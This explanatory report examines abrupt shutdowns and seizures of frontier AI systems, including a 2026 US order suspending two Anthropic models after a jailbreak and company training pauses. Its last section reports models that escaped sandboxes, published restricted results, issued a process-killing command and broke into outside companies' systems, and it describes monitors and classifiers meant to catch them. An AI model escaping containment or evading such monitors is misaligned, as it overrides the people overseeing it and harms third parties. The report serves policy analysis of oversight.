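# What Happens After a Frontier AI System Is Abruptly Shut Down or Taken Over

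## What counts as an abrupt shutdown or seizure, and how can its outcome be judged?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. An abrupt shutdown stops the system's use, training or operation with little or no notice. In a seizure of control, someone takes over the power to decide how a system or its developer operates, whether or not ownership changes. Public debate usually calls both interventions a "kill switch". Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the phrase reduces stopping to one decisive act that turns off a running machine. In practice, an intervention can reach some parts of a system but not others, and it affects people who had no say in it.

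### Models, weights and hosted services

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake on an example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then fits the model to particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying that cost again.

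A model becomes a usable system once developers add other components. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Deploying a system means making it available for use, inside the company or to outsiders. Most outsiders use a closed system through the cloud. They send a request to computers that the developer owns or rents, the model runs there, and they receive only the answer. Other companies' software can send requests the same way through an application programming interface (API), so a customer-service chatbot may depend on a model whose name its users never see.

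Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model served in this way never leave the developer's servers. The developer can therefore refuse every request from one day to the next. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use or roll back a faulty version, and a safety fix reaches only users who install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, also treats recall as impossible. Stolen weights would presumably pose the same problem.

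The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so a government might still reach the data centres that serve them. Switching off a hosted model, meanwhile, does not undo what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers, email and payment accounts, because the messages they have sent and the payments they have made remain. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's provider stops answering requests, the agent's program may continue with instructions it has already received. If a utility cuts the power, the logs that investigators need may be lost.

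### Who acts, and what they do

The developer has the widest choice of measures. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five in *Deployment corrections*: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They add that a developer can hardly enforce any of these once the weights are public.

A government that wants to restrict or shut down a domestic developer's AI system usually has to rely on the developer to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order measures ranging from limits on access to a full shutdown. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

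A foreign state can mostly enforce its laws only in its own market, although that market can be large. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order against an American developer is a foreign intervention, but it can leave the model running everywhere else. A hostile state could also attack a data centre without anyone's cooperation.

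| Measure | Who can take it | What changes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access suspended | Developer, alone or under orders | Some or all users lose the service | Internal use and training |
| Training paused | Developer, alone or under orders | Work on new or improved weights stops | Models already in service |
| Model withdrawn | Developer, alone or under orders | One model leaves the market | Other models, and copies that outsiders hold |
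| Management replaced | Board, owners, court or government | New people run the developer | Every service, if they wish |
| Ownership taken | Usually the home government | The company or its assets change hands | Every service, perhaps under the old managers |
| Infrastructure cut | Cloud operator, utility or a state | Chips, servers or electricity stop | Copies elsewhere, and effects already caused |

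Replacing management and taking ownership are seizures of control. The other four measures are shutdowns, though often only partial ones. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept developing its Astra model but paused internal activities involving it that did not meet stricter security controls. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes closing a data centre, one way of cutting infrastructure, as a last resort that is relatively straightforward technically, but only if the dangerous system exists nowhere else.

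### A hard case: an order about who may use a model

Some orders dictate who may use a model without changing who owns it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Nobody took shares in the company or replaced its managers. For users, this was an abrupt shutdown, but the department had also taken over Anthropic's decision about who its customers would be.

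There is a good argument for calling state control of a frontier system a seizure even when the company stays private. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal takeover as the extreme end of a continuum of state control. On this view, what matters is who has custody of the system, who may release it, who controls access and who has the final decision, and a state can acquire much of that power without taking ownership. The essay says Beijing has less need of a formal takeover because it can steer companies through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. Control may therefore pass to the state without a specific date on which it changed hands.

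The objection to this argument is that it would also apply to sanctions, which restrict whom companies may supply, and product recalls, which restrict what they may sell. If each of these counted as a seizure, the word would cover a large part of ordinary regulation.

One way to distinguish a shutdown from a seizure is to ask who makes the next decision after the company obeys. If an order names a fault and a restart condition, meaning a test the system must pass before it may run again, the developer can repair the fault, pass the test and reopen, so the order is a shutdown. If reopening depends instead on an official's consent, with no published standard, the official controls access for as long as the order lasts. Rozenshtein describes the June order as a "standardless export letter". If that description is right, the order was an abrupt shutdown in effect and also a narrow seizure of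 control, since it covered access to the two models but left Anthropic's ownership and management unchanged. The Kill Switch bill would be closer to a plain shutdown because it defines its triggers (including at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct) and requires measures in proportion to the danger.

### Five questions about the outcome

Whatever the label, the same five questions apply afterwards.

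1. Was harm averted?
2. Who lost service?
3. Did the danger move elsewhere?
4. Who held power afterwards?
5. Did the measure end?

A system that has stopped acting may still be dangerous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting further, from threat neutralization, which removes the cause of the danger so that containment can safely end. A period without visible incidents is weak evidence that either has been achieved. Perez notes that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so fewer visible incidents could mean that the risk has become harder to detect.

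Loss of service is the dependence cost, meaning the harm to people and organizations that relied on the system. Movement of the danger is one form of substitution, in which users or the dangerous activity move to another system. The questions about power and duration cover people whom a purely technical assessment would ignore, such as officials who gain authority and managers who lose it. An intervention can do well on some questions and badly on others. For example, it might stop an attack within an hour but create an emergency power that nobody repeals.

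### A simple test of whether an intervention pays

A rough calculation brings several of these questions together. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, H the harm it would cause if real, e the share of that harm the intervention averts, and C the intervention's total cost, including the dependence cost. Without the intervention the expected harm is p × H. With it, the expected harm falls to p × H × (1 − e), but society also pays C, and pays it even if the threat turns out to be imaginary. The intervention is worth its cost when

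p × H × e > C.

In an invented example, the chance that the threat is real is 0.1, the harm would be $10 billion, and the intervention costs $0.4 billion. If the intervention averts 60% of the harm, the expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion × 0.6 = $0.6 billion, which exceeds the cost. If it averts only 30%, the expected benefit is $0.3 billion, which is less than the cost. The intervention breaks even at e = 0.4, when it averts 40% of the harm.

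Much therefore depends on e, which substitution directly reduces. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shutdown would avert 80% of the harm if attackers had no alternative, but half of that gain is lost because they move to another model. Then e is 0.4, and the shutdown barely does more good than harm. A badly executed shutdown can even make e negative. Perez gives the example of a process plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

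The test compares an intervention only with doing nothing, so an intervention can pass without being the best choice. In the same invented case, a filter on dangerous requests that averted half the harm for $0.05 billion would have a net gain of $0.45 billion, compared with $0.2 billion for the shutdown with e at 0.6.

People rarely agree on the formula's inputs, so they can accept the formula and still reach opposite conclusions. In the dispute over the June order, as Rozenshtein recounts it, the former White House AI czar David Sacks said a way around one model's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic answered that the method had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. H was large if Sacks was right, but if Anthropic was right, H was small and e was probably small too, because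 an attacker could have used a different model.

Irreversible harm is the most serious thing the test cannot handle. The test treats a 10% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, which is reasonable for losses that a society can absorb and recover from, but much less reasonable for a catastrophe that allows no recovery. Entering an enormous H does not solve the problem, because almost any suspicion would then justify almost any intervention. Intervention can also do irreversible harm, since waiting may allow weights to escape for good, but a takeover may scatter a research team that nobody can reassemble.

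The other large omission is shifts of power. There is no accepted way to value a transfer of control over a powerful technology from a company to a ministry, or from one faction of a company to another. The officials who estimate p may also gain authority when the estimate is high. And because C is a single total, it does not show who bears the losses, which may fall on hospitals or small firms abroad while others benefit.

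### The missing comparison

Even after the event, e is hard to measure because it depends on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody observes. Selection effects also distort comparisons between cases with and without an intervention, because interventions happen where conditions were already unusual.

Shutdowns can reduce harm even when serious harm is more common after them than without them, because regulators may shut down the systems that look worst. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator faces a hundred AI incidents. It shuts down the systems in the ten that look worst, and serious harm follows in five. It leaves the other ninety alone, and serious harm follows in nine. The rate of harm is 50% after a shutdown and 10% without one. But if eight of those ten incidents would have ended in serious harm without a shutdown, the shutdowns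 prevented three cases. Judging the shutdowns therefore requires knowing how many of the ten would have ended in serious harm without them, which no record shows.

An intervention can also get too much credit. Authorities tend to act when alarm is highest, and some alarms would have faded anyway, so the calm that follows can look like a result of the intervention.

The same difficulty arises with real incidents. Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Comparing these incidents with those where the system was stopped would not by itself show what stopping achieved, because more autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped and the two groups therefore differed from the start.

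The harm that a shutdown or seizure prevents is harder to measure than the harm it causes, because customers can usually document a loss of service, while an attack that never took place leaves nothing to count.

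## What happened when the US government cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The Commerce Department issued its order on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off within hours and restored access on July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the episode as the first time the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

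### From release to order

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released both on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic separated them because it judged that the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

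Fable 5's safeguards depend heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that someone who gets past a classifier will usually reach only a harmless task. Most methods of getting past the classifiers, called jailbreaks, unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

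Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to senior officials on Thursday, June 11. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

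Several calls between officials and Anthropic followed. Sources told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*). Accounts of Anthropic's response differ. David Sacks, who still advises the White House, said that officials asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts may be partly right, since Amodei could have been willing to fix the model but not to withdraw it. Politico reported that he resisted requests to pull Fable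 5 voluntarily.

### How an order about foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Bloomberg's account of the text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and said only that it would last "until further notice".

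The "deemed export" rule in US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered users abroad, foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have let a French student in Boston use the models, which the order prohibited. It would also have cut off an American travelling in Paris, whom the order allowed to use them.

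Officials had asked Anthropic earlier the same day to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, so the global shutdown can hardly have surprised them, even though Lutnick had not literally ordered one.

### The terms of return

The models came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved US companies and federal agencies at over 100. Approving whole organizations removed the need to check each user's nationality. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards and Amazon had found the bypass in Fable 5. That order makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the technology.

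Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it is only weak evidence of how the safeguards would withstand others. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

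The agreement with the government went well beyond this repair. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded in his June 30 letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

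Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skilled effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
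- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

A scale like this could prevent some of the confusion of June 12, when Anthropic and the government had no shared definition of a serious jailbreak. But the first criterion reflects Anthropic's side of the dispute. A jailbreak scores low on it if weaker models can do the same thing, which is what Anthropic said about Amazon's finding. Officials who worry that a small breach may lead to a larger one would want the scale to measure that risk too.

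### Was harm averted?

The case for the order depends on several claims that outsiders cannot easily check.

| Claim | Who makes it | Support or denial |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic, from its own tests | More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Lutnick lifted the controls, but the figure is Anthropic's alone |
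| Fable 5's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing the view of Commerce's AI testing centre | Lutnick cited a review of the models' "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls |
| The bypass unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Administration officials, according to Fox Business | Anthropic denies it |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources, describing a government suspicion to Semafor | Semafor could not establish the basis for it, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it |

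Anthropic's tests are the most detailed evidence available. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop reported that some independent security experts also saw no proof that anyone had accessed the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

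The government's reasoning began with the strength of the underlying model. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level. Officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could bypass Fable 5's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. They did not rely only on Amazon; according to Fox Business, five other companies testing the release had also found a workaround. In remarks quoted by New Kerala (2026), Sacks said Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, and so could not credibly dismiss a bypass as minor.

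Trust in Anthropic also mattered. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly and had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body.

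Some critics suspected that the order was part of a vendetta against Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks denied any connection. Amazon's role is some evidence against a vendetta, because Amazon had a large investment in Anthropic to protect.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon had obtained with what other models could produce. Officials were also concerned about what Fable 5 might do if more of its safeguards failed, and a small breach so soon after release could look like an early warning. Anthropic answers that its safety margin exists to absorb small breaches, so a narrow jailbreak need not lead to a universal one. It also says Amazon's technique did not unlock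 the distinctive abilities of Mythos. A published test of whether that technique, or a variation on it, could unlock them would do most to settle the matter.

The settlement also makes it harder to argue that the order prevented much harm. If the danger was the reported technique, officials could have demanded the same classifier through a narrower measure or a shorter suspension. If the danger was the model's wider abilities, those returned with the model, behind safeguards that Anthropic expects someone to defeat eventually. The government can reply that the suspension gave it more than two weeks to test the safeguards and secure commitments. On the public evidence, the order probably prevented little harm, although officials may have had intelligence they could not publish.

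Whether the danger moved elsewhere depends on the same dispute. If Anthropic was right, attackers lost nothing they needed to replace. If the government was right that no other model matched Mythos, the suspension denied attackers something valuable that they could not fully replace in June. That effect may not last. The Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that US export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed once strong encryption was freely available around the world. Hosted frontier models are easier to control than encryption software was, but freely downloadable models keep improving.

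### The legal basis and the case for speed

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

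Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal authority plausible but doubts that it supports a ban this broad. His analysis depends on what exactly the government was controlling:

- **The weights** fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers whom it might need to fix the problem.
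- **Dangerous outputs**, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Whether this justifies cutting off all foreign users depends on how well Anthropic's filters work, which is the fact in dispute.
- **Remote use of the model** is the hardest to bring under the law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

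Bloomberg published the letter the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared, and its text raised further doubts. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or source code.

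Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Legion Legaltech, which challenged the order in federal court on June 23, also argued that access to a model is not a release.

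Rozenshtein wants Congress to define a process and set the standards that the June order lacked. Amodei had made a similar argument only days before the order. He thought the government should be able to block a model if independent assessors found unacceptable risks, provided the law guarded against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The dispute was therefore mainly about how the state should use this power, rather than whether it should have it.

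Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the best defence of acting fast in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, starting from the purpose of export controls. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical argument afterwards, because a government can restore access to a model but can't undo an attack. Acting fast also limits the harm from a mistaken suspension, because people depend less on a new model after three days than after three months. And a public consultation about the jailbreak would alert the people most likely to exploit it.

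This is a strong argument for a brief emergency hold, but a much weaker one for an order with no end date, no stated reasons and no criteria for restoring access. In a June 18 letter, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Officials could have answered both questions without revealing anything about the bypass.

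### Who lost service?

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so that many may have lost access, but most of them probably lost little. The research firm Gartner reasoned in *First Take* that the immediate impact was limited because the model had been live for only three days. IO+, a Dutch technology outlet, wrote in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that it was unlikely any European company had yet built its whole business around the models. Customers could also return to Opus 4.8 or use a competitor.

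The argument is less reassuring for people who defend computer systems, because Mythos 5 could find flaws that other models missed and an older model could not fully replace it. Axios, in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), wrote that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who sits on a Commerce advisory committee, urged the department to restore access so that defenders could find bugs before attackers did. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but he described lost access, not documented harm to patients or businesses.

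Some of the harm continued after July 1. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, as Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's admission about false alarms in coding and debugging partly supports her warning. Other experts feared that, to avoid similar orders, developers would start removing abilities that defenders rely on.

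Business customers' contracts also had a gap. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the 18 days from the order to its withdrawal were longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that might let a customer end the contract. The firm advises customers to negotiate terms for a government-ordered suspension, including notice, lower fees and help with moving to another model.

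The lasting damage to Anthropic's business is hard to measure. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had to consider that the government might switch off its best product. During the ban, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that Anthropic's value in 90 days could fall to about $627 billion in a bad case. After the controls ended, it raised that figure to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Much of the financial risk seems to have receded quickly, though these estimates come from one firm's model. Revenue is even less informative, because, as Weiss Ratings points out in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, two readings of annualized revenue taken about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a suspension of less than three weeks.

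### The push for AI outside American control

Foreign politicians cared more about how easily Washington had ended access than about the three days of use. Nolan (2026) collected reactions from across Europe in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The EU depends on suppliers outside its borders for more than 80% of its technology, and the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

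These reactions are consistent with the immediate damage being small. A customer who lost little in June could still conclude that a similar order two years later would be disastrous if hospitals or banks had by then built essential services on such a model. The alarm shows how seriously politicians took that possibility, but whether it changed anything depends on what they did next.

By late 2026 the results were modest. The European Commission had proposed the EU's main response, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on June 3, before the shutdown. The act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. On July 30 the Commission also opened a call for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that it hopes will attract €20 billion in public and private money, as Mayer Brown reported in *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act*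 (2026).

The act was still a proposal in November. The two members of the European Parliament responsible for it presented their draft report on November 11. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). A week later, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as legislation in progress.

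The proposed protection is also narrower than the June speeches might suggest. According to *Cloud*, an article in a German online magazine, the act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty, and protection against a remote shutdown by a non-EU state would begin only at the second. The Commission expects about 70% of government data to be at the first level, which lacks that protection. Cost is one source of resistance to going further. *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, an ITPro article, reported an estimate that the act would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's highest figure. But a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the research.

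European leaders had meanwhile become less interested in building a rival to models like Fable 5. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it, and she emphasised specialised industrial AI. That may be a sensible use of limited money, but it leaves the weakness that the June shutdown exposed. A European data centre cannot guarantee access to an American model if Washington can order the developer to withdraw it. The shutdown gave supporters of European independence a vivid example, but by late 2026 it had not led to an alternative supply of frontier AI.

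### Who held power afterwards, and did the measure end?

The government gained influence over Anthropic's releases through the dispute. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" in his June 26 letter, and to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments in his June 30 letter. He set no criteria for restoring the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

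The cutoff also affected other companies. The June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly said that it did not create mandatory licensing. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Spencer Fane argues that such a threat makes a voluntary system coercive in practice. The firm adds that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

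Other parts of the government had little say. Kessler confirmed that the June 12 order had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The AI Kill Switch Act followed later in July, after a separate incident involving OpenAI.

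The shutdown ended quickly by the standards of export controls on advanced technology. It ended because Lutnick decided that the risks had become acceptable, not because of a deadline or published test. He kept the power to reverse that decision.

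## How have AI companies restarted systems that they had paused?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided when Fable 5 could return. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own work in 2026, each company set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. None of the companies' pauses took a released model away from customers.

Most of these cases concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Each task runs in an "environment", which supplies the instructions, tools and grader. Companies usually run environments inside sandboxes, which are computing spaces isolated from other systems. In every case below, a model had acted outside the space meant to contain it.

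| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed July 20 | A long-running model got around its restrictions | Internal access to that model | Other models | OpenAI gave no figure |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident in July | Agents broke into another company's systems | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until August 28 |
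| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | Models broke into real systems during tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Released models | Several weeks for outside testers, less for internal tests |
| Anthropic, training | The same incidents | Higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Less capable models | 11 days |

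### Returning one model to limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model kept looking for ways around obstacles that had made earlier models give up. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published results that it had instructions to share only internally. OpenAI's existing tests missed this tendency. The company's controls also checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence.

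After withdrawing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user reviews it.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. This was a sensible restart condition because it tested the safeguards against known failures. OpenAI says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it did not publish the number of replays or the share caught. The model does not behave identically each time, so a replay may never reach the original misbehaviour. OpenAI also rated the severity itself, and an outside reviewer might have rated one "low-severity" miss differently.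 It was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, had the command not timed out.

### The August restart

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let that work resume piece by piece. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

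During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes and the network around them. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

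This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it allows up to an hour between the flag and the pause, which is as long as the earlier model took to find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the break-in investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

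OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports its safeguards with test results. The company took the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and surrounded them with decoy targets. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the decoys in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, the restarted run was meant to train future versions of Astra, and the current version's good behaviour cannot establish how a successor will behave after more training.

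OpenAI had a written rule, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that required safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

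### How Anthropic resumed in stages

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which an outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains what the company stopped in response, and CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused external testing for "several weeks".

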